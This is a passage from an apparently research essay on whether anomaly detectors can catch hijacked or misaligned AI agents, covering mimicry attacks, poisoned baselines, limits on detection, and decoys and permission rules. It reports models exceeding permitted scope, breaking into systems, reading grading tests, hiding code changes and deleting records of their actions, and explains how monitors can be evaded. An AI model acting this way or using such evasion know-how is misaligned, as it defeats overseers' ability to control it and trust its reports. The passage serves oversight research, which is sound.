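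A team that can check more alerts doesn't have to raise the threshold. Agent-Sentry and Google's service both pass doubtful cases to a language model, and a call to Agent-Sentry's model takes about 1.2 seconds. With this second check, a team can keep the statistical detector strict and use the language model to clear honest sessions that were flagged. At the audit's thresholds, the language model would have to review about 20 per cent of all sessions with the detector based on tool counts, or about 6 per cent with the network that uses tool order. The second check makes it easier to reduce false alarms without missing more mimicry attacks, but it makes mistakes of its own and can't help with sessions that the first detector never flags.

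The audit's detection rates also apply only to attackers who don't adapt to the detector. A test by Abbasi and colleagues suggests how much adaptation could lower them. They found that much of the signal in their non-text features came from the length of the text that tools return, which an attacker who plants instructions in that text can control. When they changed only this length in the attacked traces, the share of attacks caught fell from 77.1 to 3.3 per cent for the count-based detector and from 68.2 per cent to zero for the network that reads tool order. They didn't check whether the altered attacks would still have hijacked an agent.

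## What changes when the agent itself is the adversary?

James Anderson's 1980 report, one of the two from which automated intrusion detection grew, distinguishes two threats from inside a system in the part headed *Internal Penetration*. A masquerader uses someone else's account, which adds to the real user's activity, so surveillance should be able to detect the excess. When a legitimate user misuses their own access, there is no second person whose activity could stand out.

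The outsider in Wagner and Soto's study and someone who hijacks an AI agent both resemble the masquerader, while a misaligned agent is closer to the legitimate user. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) urge the US government to treat AI models in sensitive roles as possible insiders. By their definition, an insider has authorised access and does damage with it, deliberately or not. They cite laboratory tests in which models sabotaged work or lied about their actions, but caution that models may not behave this way once deployed.

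| | Hijacked program, 2002 | Misaligned agent |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the harm | An outsider who takes over an honest program | The agent that does the ordinary work |
| Moment of change | The takeover | Possibly none |
| Baseline | Traces of the honest program | Possibly the agent's own earlier runs |
| Knowledge needed to look normal | How the detector works and roughly what it has learned | Possibly none, if the agent acts as it always has |
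| Normal behaviour | Follows fixed code | Varies with the task and between runs |
| Harm in a single call | A narrow operation, such as opening a file | Can lie entirely in the wording of a message |
| Repeating the test | The outsider won't come back on request | Overseers can rerun the agent on the same task |

### No break-in to notice

Defenders have a chance to notice an intruder's takeover before the harm is done, and in one set of published attacks every takeover caused mismatches. They lose that chance with a misaligned agent, because nobody has to take it over.

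*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) applies MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics, to misaligned AI systems. A misaligned system inside an organisation skips the early stages, such as scouting the target and gaining entry, because it already has permission to use the internal tools. The paper describes a December 2025 incident in which an Amazon coding agent on a routine task deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. The agent had legitimate access, and no standard security alarm went off. This looks like bad judgement rather than a hidden aim, but an agent with a hidden aim could have used the same permissions.

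If an agent behaves well for months and does harm only when an opportunity comes, the baseline contains only good behavior, and a detector may still catch the harmful run if it looks different. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls misalignment that arises in training an "agentic insider threat" and argues that no test before deployment can reveal it. But this follows from the survey's definition, under which the agent always behaves correctly during evaluation. A real misaligned agent might also misbehave in tests.

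The two adversaries also need different knowledge. Wagner and Soto's attacker had to estimate the baseline, for instance by comparing several similar machines and keeping only the behaviour they shared. A misaligned agent whose usual conduct forms the baseline can avoid detection by behaving as usual, even if it doesn't know the detector exists. It would need to learn about the detector only if it wanted to do something new. Overseers also know more than their predecessors did. Bollinger and colleagues point out that an organisation knows what it asked the agent to do, what access it granted, and whose decisions the agent is supposed to support.

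### A baseline made from the agent's own past

A detector trained on an agent's past traces measures whether the agent is consistent with its past, which is evidence of honesty only if somebody has established that the past was honest. Suppose a coding agent has never run its tests but has always reported that they passed. The detector would treat an edit followed directly by a report as normal, and it would raise an alarm if the agent ran the tests one day.

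The same problem arises with people. Pistillo and colleagues cite Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official who passed counterintelligence information to an adversary state, and note that some insiders have hidden such conduct for decades. A profile of such an insider's working habits during those years would have included the spying.

Most research on contaminated baselines concerns outside attacks that get into the training data. In 2008, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues tried to clean the data automatically in *Casting out Demons*. They divided 300 hours of network traffic into three-hour slices and trained a small model on each. The models then voted on every packet in another 100 hours of traffic, and the team discarded packets that too many models classified as abnormal. An attack that lasts a few hours contaminates only a few models, so the others can outvote them.

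Cleaning the training data worked very well for brief attacks. The team tested this with Anagram, the detector that stores runs of bytes from network packets. When they trained it on uncleaned traffic, it caught none of the attack packets on three servers, because the training data contained the same kind of attack. After cleaning, it caught all of them, with a false-positive rate of at most 0.34 per cent.

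Cleaning fails when the attack is always there. Let *q* be the share of slices that contain the attack, and *V* the largest share of "abnormal" votes a packet may receive and still stay in the baseline. If all votes count equally and the contaminated models accept the attack, at most 1 − *q* of the models object to it. The method can therefore remove the attack only if

1 − *q* > *V*

At *V* = 0.35, an attack present in 65 per cent or more of the slices stays in the baseline. When Cretu and colleagues planted one attack in every slice and in the data for the final model, detection fell from 100 per cent to between 29 and 38 per cent. If an agent is misaligned from the start, its habits could likewise appear in every slice.

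Their remedy was for several sites to share models of abnormal traffic, since an attacker would struggle to contaminate all the sites at once. That assumption is reasonable for an outsider, but organisations that run copies of the same AI model might all have recorded the same misconduct as normal. A baseline built from other AI models could avoid this, and Cho and colleagues found that one automaton fitted the traces of four models. Such a baseline would show whether the agent acts like the other models, which is useful only if those models are honest.

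Even a small amount of contamination in the training data can make a detector much less accurate. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, tested eleven detectors on data from a water-treatment test plant. With clean training data, an autoencoder that reads sequences, the same broad type as Trajectory Guard, performed best, with an F1 score of 0.88. When the team added attack samples equal to 1 per cent of the normal training data, the autoencoder's score fell to about 0.44. Four simpler detectors never lost more than 0.07 in F1, but even with clean training data they missed 29 to 42 per cent of attacks, compared with 20 per cent for the autoencoder.

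The data were sensor readings, and Ozbek and colleagues set the thresholds with clean, labelled data that the overseer of a misaligned agent might not have. The exact figures won't carry over to tool calls, but they suggest that a detector's score on clean data is a poor guide to its performance with a contaminated baseline. Generating extra variations of the normal data doesn't solve this, because it can spread the contamination, as *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) notes.

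That leaves people to check the record. Several interviewees told Bollinger and colleagues that operators review an agent's work less closely as it proves useful. If so, the check may be weakest for the agents with the longest history of useful work.

### How much honest behaviour varies

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six language models ten times on each of 19 tasks (1,140 runs) to measure how much an agent's behaviour varies when it repeats a task. The simulated tools always gave the same answer to the same request, so any differences between runs came from the models.

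Yagubyan compared the order of tools by counting the changes needed to turn one run's sequence into another's:

similarity = 1 − (number of changes) / (length of the longer run)

Two five-call runs that differ in one call score 0.8. The average score was 0.87 for the order of tools and 0.69 for the arguments. The argument score is the share of argument values that two matching calls had in common. When the request was ambiguous, the averages fell to 0.79 and 0.52. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may score differently.

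Differences in arguments were not significantly related to whether the agent completed the task. Many were harmless, such as a search phrased differently, so a detector that flagged every unfamiliar argument would raise many false alarms. But a detector that ignored arguments could miss much of the harm in a call.

This matters more for agents than it did for Unix programs. Wagner and Soto thought that a hijacked mail program could do only limited damage to the rest of the machine by altering the wording of messages. But an agent's main work may be to write messages, code and recommendations that people act on. A misaligned agent could do serious harm by changing only the text it writes, while still making the expected calls in the expected order.

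### Why a clean trace is weak evidence

Malware analysts have long had to judge actions that can serve both honest and harmful ends. *Evasive Intelligence* (Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a scheduled task, which may help malware survive a restart or automate a chore, and an upload to a cloud folder, which may be theft or a backup. An AI agent can likewise approve a payment, change a configuration or silence an alert as part of its job, and each of these actions can be harmful in other circumstances.

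Malware analysts compare how a program behaves in a test environment with how it behaves on a real machine. Even the trace from the real machine may be misleading, because the program may still be hiding something. Aonzo and colleagues argue by analogy that a lack of evidence of harm doesn't show that an AI agent is harmless, especially if it can adapt to observation. They report no experiment of their own, and they don't claim that agents are malware.

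How much a clean trace should reassure an overseer depends on how often each kind of agent produces one. By Bayes' rule,

odds of honesty after a clean trace = odds before × *P*(clean | honest) / *P*(clean | misaligned)

If honest runs always look normal and 30 per cent of misaligned runs do too, as in Datadog's experiment, a clean trace multiplies the odds that a run is honest by about 3.3. If 90 per cent of misaligned runs look normal, the factor is only about 1.1. For a perfect imitator, the factor is 1, so a clean trace is no evidence of honesty.

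Timing may be an especially weak sign. All three experts whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed about behavioural signs doubted that it could reliably expose a rogue system. One expected such a system to keep human working hours. Another thought its timing might not differ at all, because a long harmful project can consist of steps that each take an ordinary amount of time. The experts put more trust in signs in what a system produces, for example when it does far more than the task requires. Nobody has yet tested these informed opinions on a confirmed case.

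### What belongs in M?

Wagner and Soto's overlap test does not require the adversary to be an outsider, so in form it also applies to a misaligned agent. The difficulty is writing down *M*, the set of traces that achieve the adversary's goal.

In 2002, a computer could search *M* because somebody had supplied the steps of a known attack and knew what each call did. A misaligned agent's goal may be unknown. One person interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues warned that it might be something no defender would think to look for. Even a familiar goal, such as persuading a manager to make a bad decision, has no fixed list of steps.

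Harm also depends on facts outside the trace. The assistant that moves a meeting uses the same three tools whether it sends a colleague the new time or sends a stranger the company's accounts. A detector that reads only tool names has to accept this sequence, so we know without a search that some of the sequences it accepts are in *M*. It is still unknown how much harm an agent could do with those sequences.

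Giving the detector the arguments and the user's request would make *A*, the set of traces it accepts, more precise. But testing the overlap would then require a rule for which wordings are harmful in which circumstances, and anomaly detection was attractive partly because it seemed to avoid needing one.

Some harm doesn't fit into a single trace. Bollinger and colleagues note that an agent may drift from its purpose or gather resources so gradually that the problem is visible only across a long series of runs. If *M* contains only single runs, the test can't include this kind of harm.

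### Where overseers have the advantage

Overseers can reduce the overlap between *A* and *M* by shrinking either set. Wagner and Soto advised keeping the baseline as small and precise as possible, which shrinks *A*. Narrow permissions shrink *M*, because a harmful plan that needs a missing tool no longer works. Aonzo and colleagues recommend giving an agent only the access it needs and adding a check before high-impact actions. Limiting access can't prevent harm that an agent can do with the permissions its job requires, and organisations don't always keep access narrow. Pistillo and colleagues report that the US military has put AI models on classified networks, and that agents built by its staff may work with its most sensitive unclassified data.

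An agent's calls are also much easier to interpret than system calls. Stide recorded only that a program had opened a file, but an overseer can read the whole e-mail an agent is about to send and compare it with the user's request. The agent's own explanation needs more caution, because Bollinger and colleagues warn that a system may give plausible reasons for its actions while concealing their real scope.

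Finally, overseers can run the same agent on the same task many times, which they can't do with an intruder or a human employee. Yagubyan's experiment shows that comparing runs is practical. When two runs differed, the first difference came within the first two steps 60 per cent of the time. If an agent misbehaves in only some runs, repetition gives overseers more chances to see the misbehaviour.

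Repetition helps less if the agent misbehaves the same way every time, because the runs will then agree. It also helps less if the agent can tell it is being tested. Aonzo and colleagues cite early evidence that researchers can distinguish test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of some language models. This shows that the models carry the relevant information, but not that they act on it. In case they do, Aonzo and colleagues recommend running each task in several versions of the test environment and reporting the worst result.

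## Could a capable misaligned agent imitate benign temporal statistics?

A misaligned agent whose own past supplied the baseline can pass by carrying on as before. It has to imitate only if it wants to do something new, or if overseers built the baseline from other agents. In that case, four conditions have to hold:

1. The agent knows roughly what the detector counts as normal.
2. It can produce actions with the required frequencies, order and timing.
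3. It can reach its harmful aim through behaviour that the detector accepts.
4. It is disposed to try.

Researchers have often measured how well language models produce requested frequencies, though mostly with coin flips and dice rolls rather than tool calls. There is much less evidence on whether a model would try to imitate a baseline.

### Knowing the baseline

Wagner and Soto's attacker was an outsider who had to estimate the baseline from similar machines. An AI agent can estimate it more easily, because it produces some of the traces itself and shares its patterns of behavior with every other copy of the same model. Those patterns may even be a reasonable guide to a baseline built from other models, since Cho and colleagues found that a single automaton fitted the traces of four models.

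It is less clear how much this knowledge would help an attacker. Seeing most of the benign traces hardly helped Dang's simulated attackers, but Praetor also checked arguments, so we can infer little from this result about a detector that uses only temporal statistics.

An agent that doesn't know what the detector measures could try to find out. A cybersecurity director interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues expected a misaligned agent inside an organisation to first map the security tools that monitor it, and then work only through approved software. The mapping might expose the agent, because the most visible signs in this scenario would be visits to parts of the system that nobody normally uses. This is one expert's forecast, and Bollinger and colleagues know of no confirmed case to check it against.

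### How close does the imitation have to be?

Statistics sets a limit on what any detector can do against a good imitation. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that a benign run leaves the record *x*, and *Q*(*x*) the probability that a harmful run does. The total variation distance between the two distributions is

*d* = ½ Σ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|

where the sum runs over all possible records. It is 0 if harmful and benign runs leave the same records equally often, and 1 if no record could come from both. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, give an equivalent description: *d* is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of outcomes.

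A detector, whatever its method, picks out a set of records to flag. Its detection rate is the probability that a harmful run falls in that set, and its false-positive rate is the probability that a benign run does. The difference between them therefore can't exceed the largest possible difference:

detection rate − false-positive rate ≤ *d*

If *d* is 0.1 and the defender accepts a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the detector can catch at most 11 per cent of harmful runs. A better algorithm can't raise that limit without more data. If 2 per cent of runs were harmful, precision would be at most 0.18, which means at least about 4.5 false alerts for every true one.

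The same inequality can be used to estimate how much a set of attacks differs from honest work. The tool-count detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested caught 77.1 per cent of attacks and flagged 19.2 per cent of attack-free traces, so *d* was at least about 0.58 for those attacks, which nobody had disguised. For a misaligned agent trying to look normal, *d* is unknown, because measuring it would require recorded runs of such an agent.

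The limit also depends on what the record contains. Suppose every benign run is A A B B and every harmful run is A B A B. If the detector records only how often each call occurs, the runs look identical and *d* is 0. If it also records the order, *d* is 1, and a simple rule can catch every harmful run with no false alarms. An agent that matches benign runs on a few statistics may therefore still differ from them on others. Adding order, timing or arguments to the record can increase *d* but never reduce it.

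Overseers can also pool several runs. If an agent's runs are independent and each differs from honest work by *d*, the distance over *n* runs is at most 1 − (1 − *d*)^*n*. At *d* = 0.1, pooling could raise the limit from 0.1 for one run to 0.65 for ten. But pooling can't help against a perfect imitation, and it helps much less if the agent misbehaves in only one of the ten runs.

A short record is easier to imitate because honest behaviour varies more by chance over fewer calls. If an honest agent chooses between two tools with equal probability, the share of calls that go to each tool will differ from 0.5 by an average of 0.12 over ten calls, but by only about 0.013 over 1,000. A rough imitation can therefore look like an honest run over ten calls and still be detectable over a thousand.

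### Can a language model produce the right frequencies?

In most studies of this ability, researchers tell a model which distribution to use, ask for many samples and compare them with that distribution. The simplest version is a biased coin. *Failure to Mix* (2025) asked models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise, and found that they struggled even with this.

Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested how well 11 models could sample from 15 probability distributions without running code. When a model had to give 1,000 samples in one response, the median model passed a statistical test on only one of the 15 distributions, and the best passed on six. When each sample came from a separate request, ten of the 11 models failed on all 15. With 1,000 samples, the tests can detect small errors, but some of the errors were large.

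Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, told three of Google's Gemini models to act as a patrol that inspects one of four servers, choosing each with equal probability. If the models did this, an attacker who watched the patrol and picked the least inspected server would succeed 75 per cent of the time. Over 1,024 separate requests, the models chose one server so rarely that such an attacker would have succeeded 96.6 to 99.9 per cent of the time.

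The models usually interpret the request correctly. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found that a model can describe a distribution accurately and still give nearly the same output each time it is asked for a sample. They link this to instruction tuning, since the tuned models did worse than their untuned versions in every family they could compare. Similarly, when Gu and colleagues asked for a random digit, one tuned model put 69 per cent of its probability on a single digit, whereas its untuned version gave every digit between about 6 and 14 per cent.

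Unlike a model answering separate requests, an agent in the middle of a task can see what it has already done. Gu and colleagues found that this helps a model match target frequencies. When a Gemini model could see all its earlier samples, it came reasonably close to choosing ten digits equally often. But it tended to jump away from the digit it had just chosen, which a fair sampler wouldn't do. When the model wrote a long list in one go, the digits sometimes repeated in a cycle of ten. A detector that only counted digits could have accepted such a list, but one that checked their order would have rated it highly suspicious.

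Code helps models sample from a distribution, but less reliably than one might expect. When Gu and colleagues let the Gemini models use code, the models wrote a correct sampling program, but the test environment started the random number generator from the same state each time, so separate requests produced the same answer. When instructed to avoid this, the newer model sampled correctly and the older one did so only sometimes. Models could also convert a random number they were given into a sample from the right distribution, but they lacked their own source of randomness. If a monitored agent runs code, that may also appear in its trace, although it would hardly stand out in the trace of a coding agent.

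Training can reduce the weakness too. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports substantial improvements in 12 models, including on kinds of distribution absent from the training data. Arabi and colleagues trained a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model for about an hour on one processor. When asked to give "heads" a probability of 0.005, the model gave it 0.678 before training and 0.041 afterwards. On five families of distribution it had never seen, training reduced the sampling error by 36 per cent, but the typical distance was still about 0.38.

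The coin also shows how small errors add up. On a single toss, the trained model's distance from the requested distribution is only 0.036, so no test could do much better than guessing. Over 100 tosses, a rule that flags three or more heads would catch the model 78 per cent of the time and wrongly flag a correct coin only 1.4 per cent of the time. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls would need much smaller errors per call to pass a detector that uses the whole trace.

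A language model that is poor at following a distribution on request, the skill tested in these studies, can still imitate a baseline that records how it usually works. It produces the right frequencies, biases included, by working as usual. The weakness matters when an agent has to match somebody else's habits or compensate for extra steps it has added for its own purposes.

Coin tosses and dice rolls are also not much like tool calls, because each toss or roll is independent, whereas each of an agent's actions depends heavily on the one before. An imitator has to reproduce these dependencies as well as the total for each action. None of the sampling studies tested whether a model could reproduce the order of an agent's tool calls, and newer models have since replaced many of the models they used.

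### Is timing harder to imitate?

The experts who spoke to Bollinger and colleagues doubted that timing could serve as the main signal, partly because an agent doing ordinary stepwise work might not need to imitate benign timing. One expert, drawing on experience with human attackers, said that they made their timing irregular once they realised that perfectly regular activity gave them away. Defenders then looked for patterns in the irregularity, and attackers adapted again. The expert thought an advanced AI system could anticipate the next round.

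Bollinger and colleagues list activity at a non-human pace, such as several days of uninterrupted code changes, as an observable trace, but describe it as "easily mimicked". They add that timing may still expose unsophisticated systems.

But the experts were mostly considering how to tell an autonomous AI system from a human, or from an AI tool that a human directs. An overseer monitoring an AI agent already knows it is a machine. The baseline also reflects a machine's pace, so working at night or answering within a second would be normal.

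A misaligned agent could give itself away if its timing departs from what is usual for its kind of work. In *Whetstones*, a technical report on malicious software, Luo (2026) found that software trained against detectors moved its timing closer to that of benign programs, but judged timing the hardest feature to imitate.

How hard it would be for an AI agent to imitate benign timing probably depends on what the detector records. An agent can pause before a call, but it doesn't control how quickly a tool replies or how busy the computers running the model are. This makes benign timing noisy, so a wider range of timings would look normal. But extra steps take extra time, which an agent can't remove by pausing. A detector that records when each call started and finished would be harder to evade than one that records only the hours of activity. No experiment described here measured how hard either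 would be for a misaligned agent to evade.

### Does the harmful aim fit?

Perfect control over frequencies and timing doesn't help an agent whose aim requires actions that the detector rejects. Wagner and Soto's attacker had to give up an interactive shell to get a trace that passed, and an agent might have to give up even more. Open-ended work, where baselines are looser, leaves more room for harm. For example, attacks on Dang's research agent succeeded far more often than attacks on the customer-service agent.

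An aim that requires fewer actions is also harder to detect from their frequency. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls a week, 20 of which send e-mails. If its aim requires 50 additional e-mails, the share of e-mails rises from 2 per cent to 6.7 per cent. If a single e-mail to the right person is enough, the share rises only to 2.1 per cent, which is well within ordinary variation. Monitoring frequency is therefore a better safeguard against harm that depends on volume, such as copying a large archive, than against one consequential message.

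If the agent replaces an expected e-mail with a harmful one, the frequencies don't change. A minor incident at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was close to this case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 had the job of inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, it submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. Filling in a web form was a normal part of the job, but the choice of form and what the model wrote in it made the action harmful. A detector of temporal statistics might well have flagged nothing, although no score for that trace has been published. The harmful action resembled ordinary work because of the assignment, not because the model was trying to imitate it.

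Some harmful behaviour may be hard for an agent to disguise. The experts who spoke to Bollinger and colleagues expected a rogue system to show a mismatch between ability and purpose, such as using the methods of a state intelligence service against a target with hardly any defences. One of them also thought the first rogue systems might act strangely instead of efficiently, and gave the example of an AI system that tried to submit invented research to a public software project. A system that behaved this way would be poor at imitating benign activity, even if it were highly capable.

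Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) suggest in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that an AI system trying to avoid suspicion could prefer misbehaviour that looks like an honest mistake. Honest agents also make mistakes, so a baseline of real work will contain some. If overseers tolerate some rate of errors, deliberate errors at that rate need not change the statistics.

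### Would an agent try?

Kovařík and colleagues list three things an AI system needs before it can scheme against its evaluators: aims its developers don't want, the ability to reason strategically, and an understanding of its situation, including whether it is being tested. They found some evidence for each in the models of 2025, mostly from simulated settings.

More recent evidence comes from incidents that affected real systems. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Anthropic reported minimal impact.

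These cases show models treating a restriction as an obstacle to get past, but they don't show models imitating a baseline. An agent can discover a limit on which pages a tool can fetch by trying to fetch a blocked page. A statistical detector, however, compares the agent's behavior with a record the agent may never see, and nothing in the published descriptions suggests that Claude was trying to match such a record.

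Two other reports describe more serious behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs during tests of hacking ability at the UK AI Security Institute, and that these actions affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during exercises. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

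In those four cases, the models kept trying to solve the exercise they had been given, and sometimes tried to stop. Anthropic states that Claude "never attempted to conceal evidence of its actions", which is evidence against a disposition to imitate, at least in these models and this setting. But a model that believes it is doing an assigned exercise has little reason to hide. Anthropic searched for similar cases by scanning about 481 million transcripts, then reviewing more closely the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. Because the first scan looked for signs of internet access, it can't show whether models disguised harmful work in other settings.

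Models have acted covertly in artificial tests. In case studies on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes agents that altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript or coached a human to act for them. An agent that hides a code change is trying to keep a person from noticing one act. To imitate benign temporal statistics, an agent would also have to shape a whole sequence of actions to fit a statistical record, and the case studies don't report any agent doing this.

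An agent may adapt to a detector without trying to deceive it, or even thinking about being monitored. Because Praetor lets an agent try again after a blocked call, a persistent agent might keep trying alternatives until one passes, much as Claude found another route to the pages it was trying to reach. This is an inference from two separate observations, and Dang's tests did not cover an agent with aims of its own.

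Training could have a similar effect. Kovařík and colleagues cite mimicry in plants, where weeds come to resemble a crop because farmers pull up the ones that look different. They also cite an OpenAI model that developers penalised for showing deceptive reasoning. It eventually learned to hide the signs of it while continuing the unwanted behaviour. If developers used an anomaly detector's alarms to decide which agents to retrain or discard, they might favour agents whose misbehaviour looks normal, even if neither they nor the agents intended this.

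Good behaviour in tests can't settle the matter, for a reason that Kovařík and colleagues illustrate with a coding assistant. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the assistant is misaligned, and that a misaligned one writes insecure code at random in 1 per cent of tasks. The probability that it passes 1,000 tests without a fault is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

so a perfect result would reduce the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned assistant can recognise tests and behaves well in all of them, it will always pass. The odds then stay at 50:50, however many tests the developers run.

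### What researchers have shown, and what they have not tested

None of the work described here combines the four conditions in one experiment. An agent whose own habits formed the baseline may already meet the first condition and much of the second without trying. The sampling studies suggest that an agent that has to match unfamiliar habits over hundreds of calls would find precise imitation difficult without code or special training.

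| Condition | Shown | Inferred | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing the baseline | Simulated outsiders gained little from seeing most of one baseline, when the detector also checked arguments | An agent's habits are a fair guide to the baseline for its kind of work | How well an agent can work out what a detector has learned |
| Producing the frequencies and timing | Models often sample badly when left to themselves, and better with code or training | An agent reproduces its own habits without sampling on request; experts think timing is easy to imitate | Whether an agent can keep to an unfamiliar order and rhythm of tool calls while pursuing another aim |
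| Fitting the aim inside accepted behaviour | Some harmful traces follow an accepted order, and attacks succeed more often in open-ended work | One consequential act is easier to hide than many small ones | How much harm a misaligned agent could do within a baseline from real use |
| Being disposed to try | Models have worked around restrictions, and have acted covertly in artificial tests | An agent might treat a detector that blocks calls as one more restriction | Whether a model would imitate a baseline without being told to |

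## What can overseers check besides the pattern of actions?

A misaligned agent may go undetected by a monitor of temporal statistics if it works as it always has. Overseers can also collect evidence that doesn't depend on how typical a run looks, such as which files the agent's programs opened, where its data went and what it wrote.

### Recording what an agent's programs do

An agent's trace usually comes from the agent's own software and shows only what the agent asked for. If the agent runs a script, the trace contains that one command but not what the script does. In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) used system calls, as stide had. They ran agents in an isolated virtual machine and recorded the system calls and network connections of every program the agents started. In one run, a single action in the agent's own log involved 35 connections to a registry of academic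 publications.

Stide learned which sequences of calls were normal, whereas AgentSpy's security check applies fixed rules to single calls. For example, an agent must never read a private key and may contact only approved hosts. Padding doesn't help an attacker evade these rules, and past misconduct can't loosen them as it can loosen a learned baseline.

Bühler and colleagues tested the rules on five tasks, one for each kind of attack, whose guidance files contained harmful instructions. They ran each task five times. The agent carried out the instructions in 18 of the 25 runs, and AgentSpy caught 14 of those. All four misses involved a backdoor that changed a setting inside the agent's own workspace. The agent had permission to write there, and the change would do harm only later. AgentSpy raised no alert in the 32 runs without harmful behaviour, but that is too few runs to rule out a false-positive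 rate as high as 11 per cent.

The recordings can also show how an agent reached a correct result. Bühler and colleagues had three models attempt 77 tasks, three times each. In 88 cases, a model passed all of a task's tests in all three runs. Two of the researchers read AgentSpy's reports on these cases and found activity unrelated to the task in 16 of them (18 per cent). A case counted if any of its three runs contained such activity, so the share of individual runs may be lower. The most common kind was contacting an online service that the task didn't require, which may be harmless. But in six cases, the agent had read the tests used to grade its work.

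An independent record is also harder for the agent to falsify. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability broke into parts of the company's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's investigation found some models had tried to hide misconduct by deleting or altering records of their actions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the agents gained administrator access to a research cluster. A recorder is therefore trustworthy only if it runs somewhere the agent can't control.

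Even a complete record of which files an agent used and which connections it made reveals little about their content. It can show that the agent wrote a report for a manager, but not that the report gives bad advice.

### Decoy tools and credentials

An overseer can also plant decoys that no honest task requires the agent to use. *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) added three fake tools with openly malicious names to an agent's real ones and planted five fake credentials. It also checked arguments such as account numbers and e-mail domains against a list of approved values. The list resembles the argument limits that Praetor learns from traces, except that the operator writes it.

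The AgentShield tests included 512 attacks on each of four models in the AgentDojo benchmark. AgentShield detected 117 of the 129 attacks that GPT-4o-mini agents obeyed (90.7 per cent) and all 125 that GPT-5-mini agents obeyed. It raised no false alarms in 485 ordinary runs with GPT-4o-mini, so its false-positive rate there is probably below 0.8 per cent. Even at 0.8 per cent, about 70 per cent of its alerts would be right if 2 per cent of sessions were hijacked. The statistical detectors would have far lower precision at the same hijacking rate.

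Two details weaken this result. Rassul and Rashid report elsewhere in the paper that none of 512 attacks on an undefended GPT-5-mini succeeded, which is hard to reconcile with 125 successes. The 125 may include runs in which the agent only began to follow the attacker. The decoys also triggered few of the alerts. On GPT-4o-mini, the fake tools triggered 15 alerts and the list of approved values triggered 120. The fake credentials triggered none in the standard tests on that model because its agents had no files to browse.

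Rassul and Rashid then wrote 48 attacks for adversaries who knew some or all of the defence, and planned 1,728 runs across the four models. Of the two commercial models, GPT-5-mini refused every attack. On the other, GPT-4o-mini, which is an old model by now, 43 attacks succeeded and all were detected. On the two open models, 41 attacks succeeded and seven of them went undetected, all because of two gaps in the argument check.

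All these attacks came from outsiders who planted text for the agent to read. Such outsiders can't see the agent's tools, but a misaligned agent can see them and might recognise one with an openly malicious name as a trap. In some tests, the planted text included a warning that a fake tool was a trap, and agents still called the fake tools 87 times. That is evidence of how these models handle conflicting instructions, not of how an agent with its own aims would behave. A subtler decoy might fool a misaligned agent, but honest agents would also be more likely to use it by mistake. Rassul and Rashid also acknowledge that an attack using only real tools and approved recipients would get past every layer.

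### Limits on data and permissions

Agent-Sentry learned from earlier runs which data sources were normal for each call. Data-flow tracking replaces that learned pattern with a rule. The system labels each piece of data by its source, keeps the label attached while the agent uses the data, and checks the label before a call goes out. For example, a rule might block any payment whose recipient was determined by text from an unknown web page, however ordinary the payment looks.

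Rassul and Rashid briefly describe two such systems. FIDES stops untrusted data from influencing an agent's actions, but developers have to rewrite the agent's planner. CaMeL tracks which data influenced each tool call and offers provable security, but agents complete 77 per cent of tasks with it, compared with 84 per cent without it.

Tracking the source of instructions helps mainly against hijacking. A misaligned agent can cause harm without reading any outside text, so its harmful decisions could carry only trusted labels. Rules about where data may go are more useful against such an agent. If a rule blocks sending the company's accounts outside the company, the assistant that reschedules meetings can't send them to a stranger, whatever its reasons, though it could still send a colleague misleading advice.

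Narrow permissions work the same way, and overseers can apply them without knowing which agents are honest. But overseers have to make sure the limits hold. In the July incident, OpenAI had tried to isolate the models from the internet, and the models got around the controls.

### Comparing groups of agents

Rules and decoys catch only what somebody thought to forbid or to bait. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, looked for misconduct without a list of what counts as misconduct. Their tool compares groups of traces, for instance from different models doing the same tasks:

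1. A language model summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for the likely reason, leaving out details specific to the task.
2. A second model turns the summaries into vectors, and the tool places them on a flat map where similar actions lie close together.
3. The tool estimates how densely each group's actions fill each part of the map, and compares that with the other groups.
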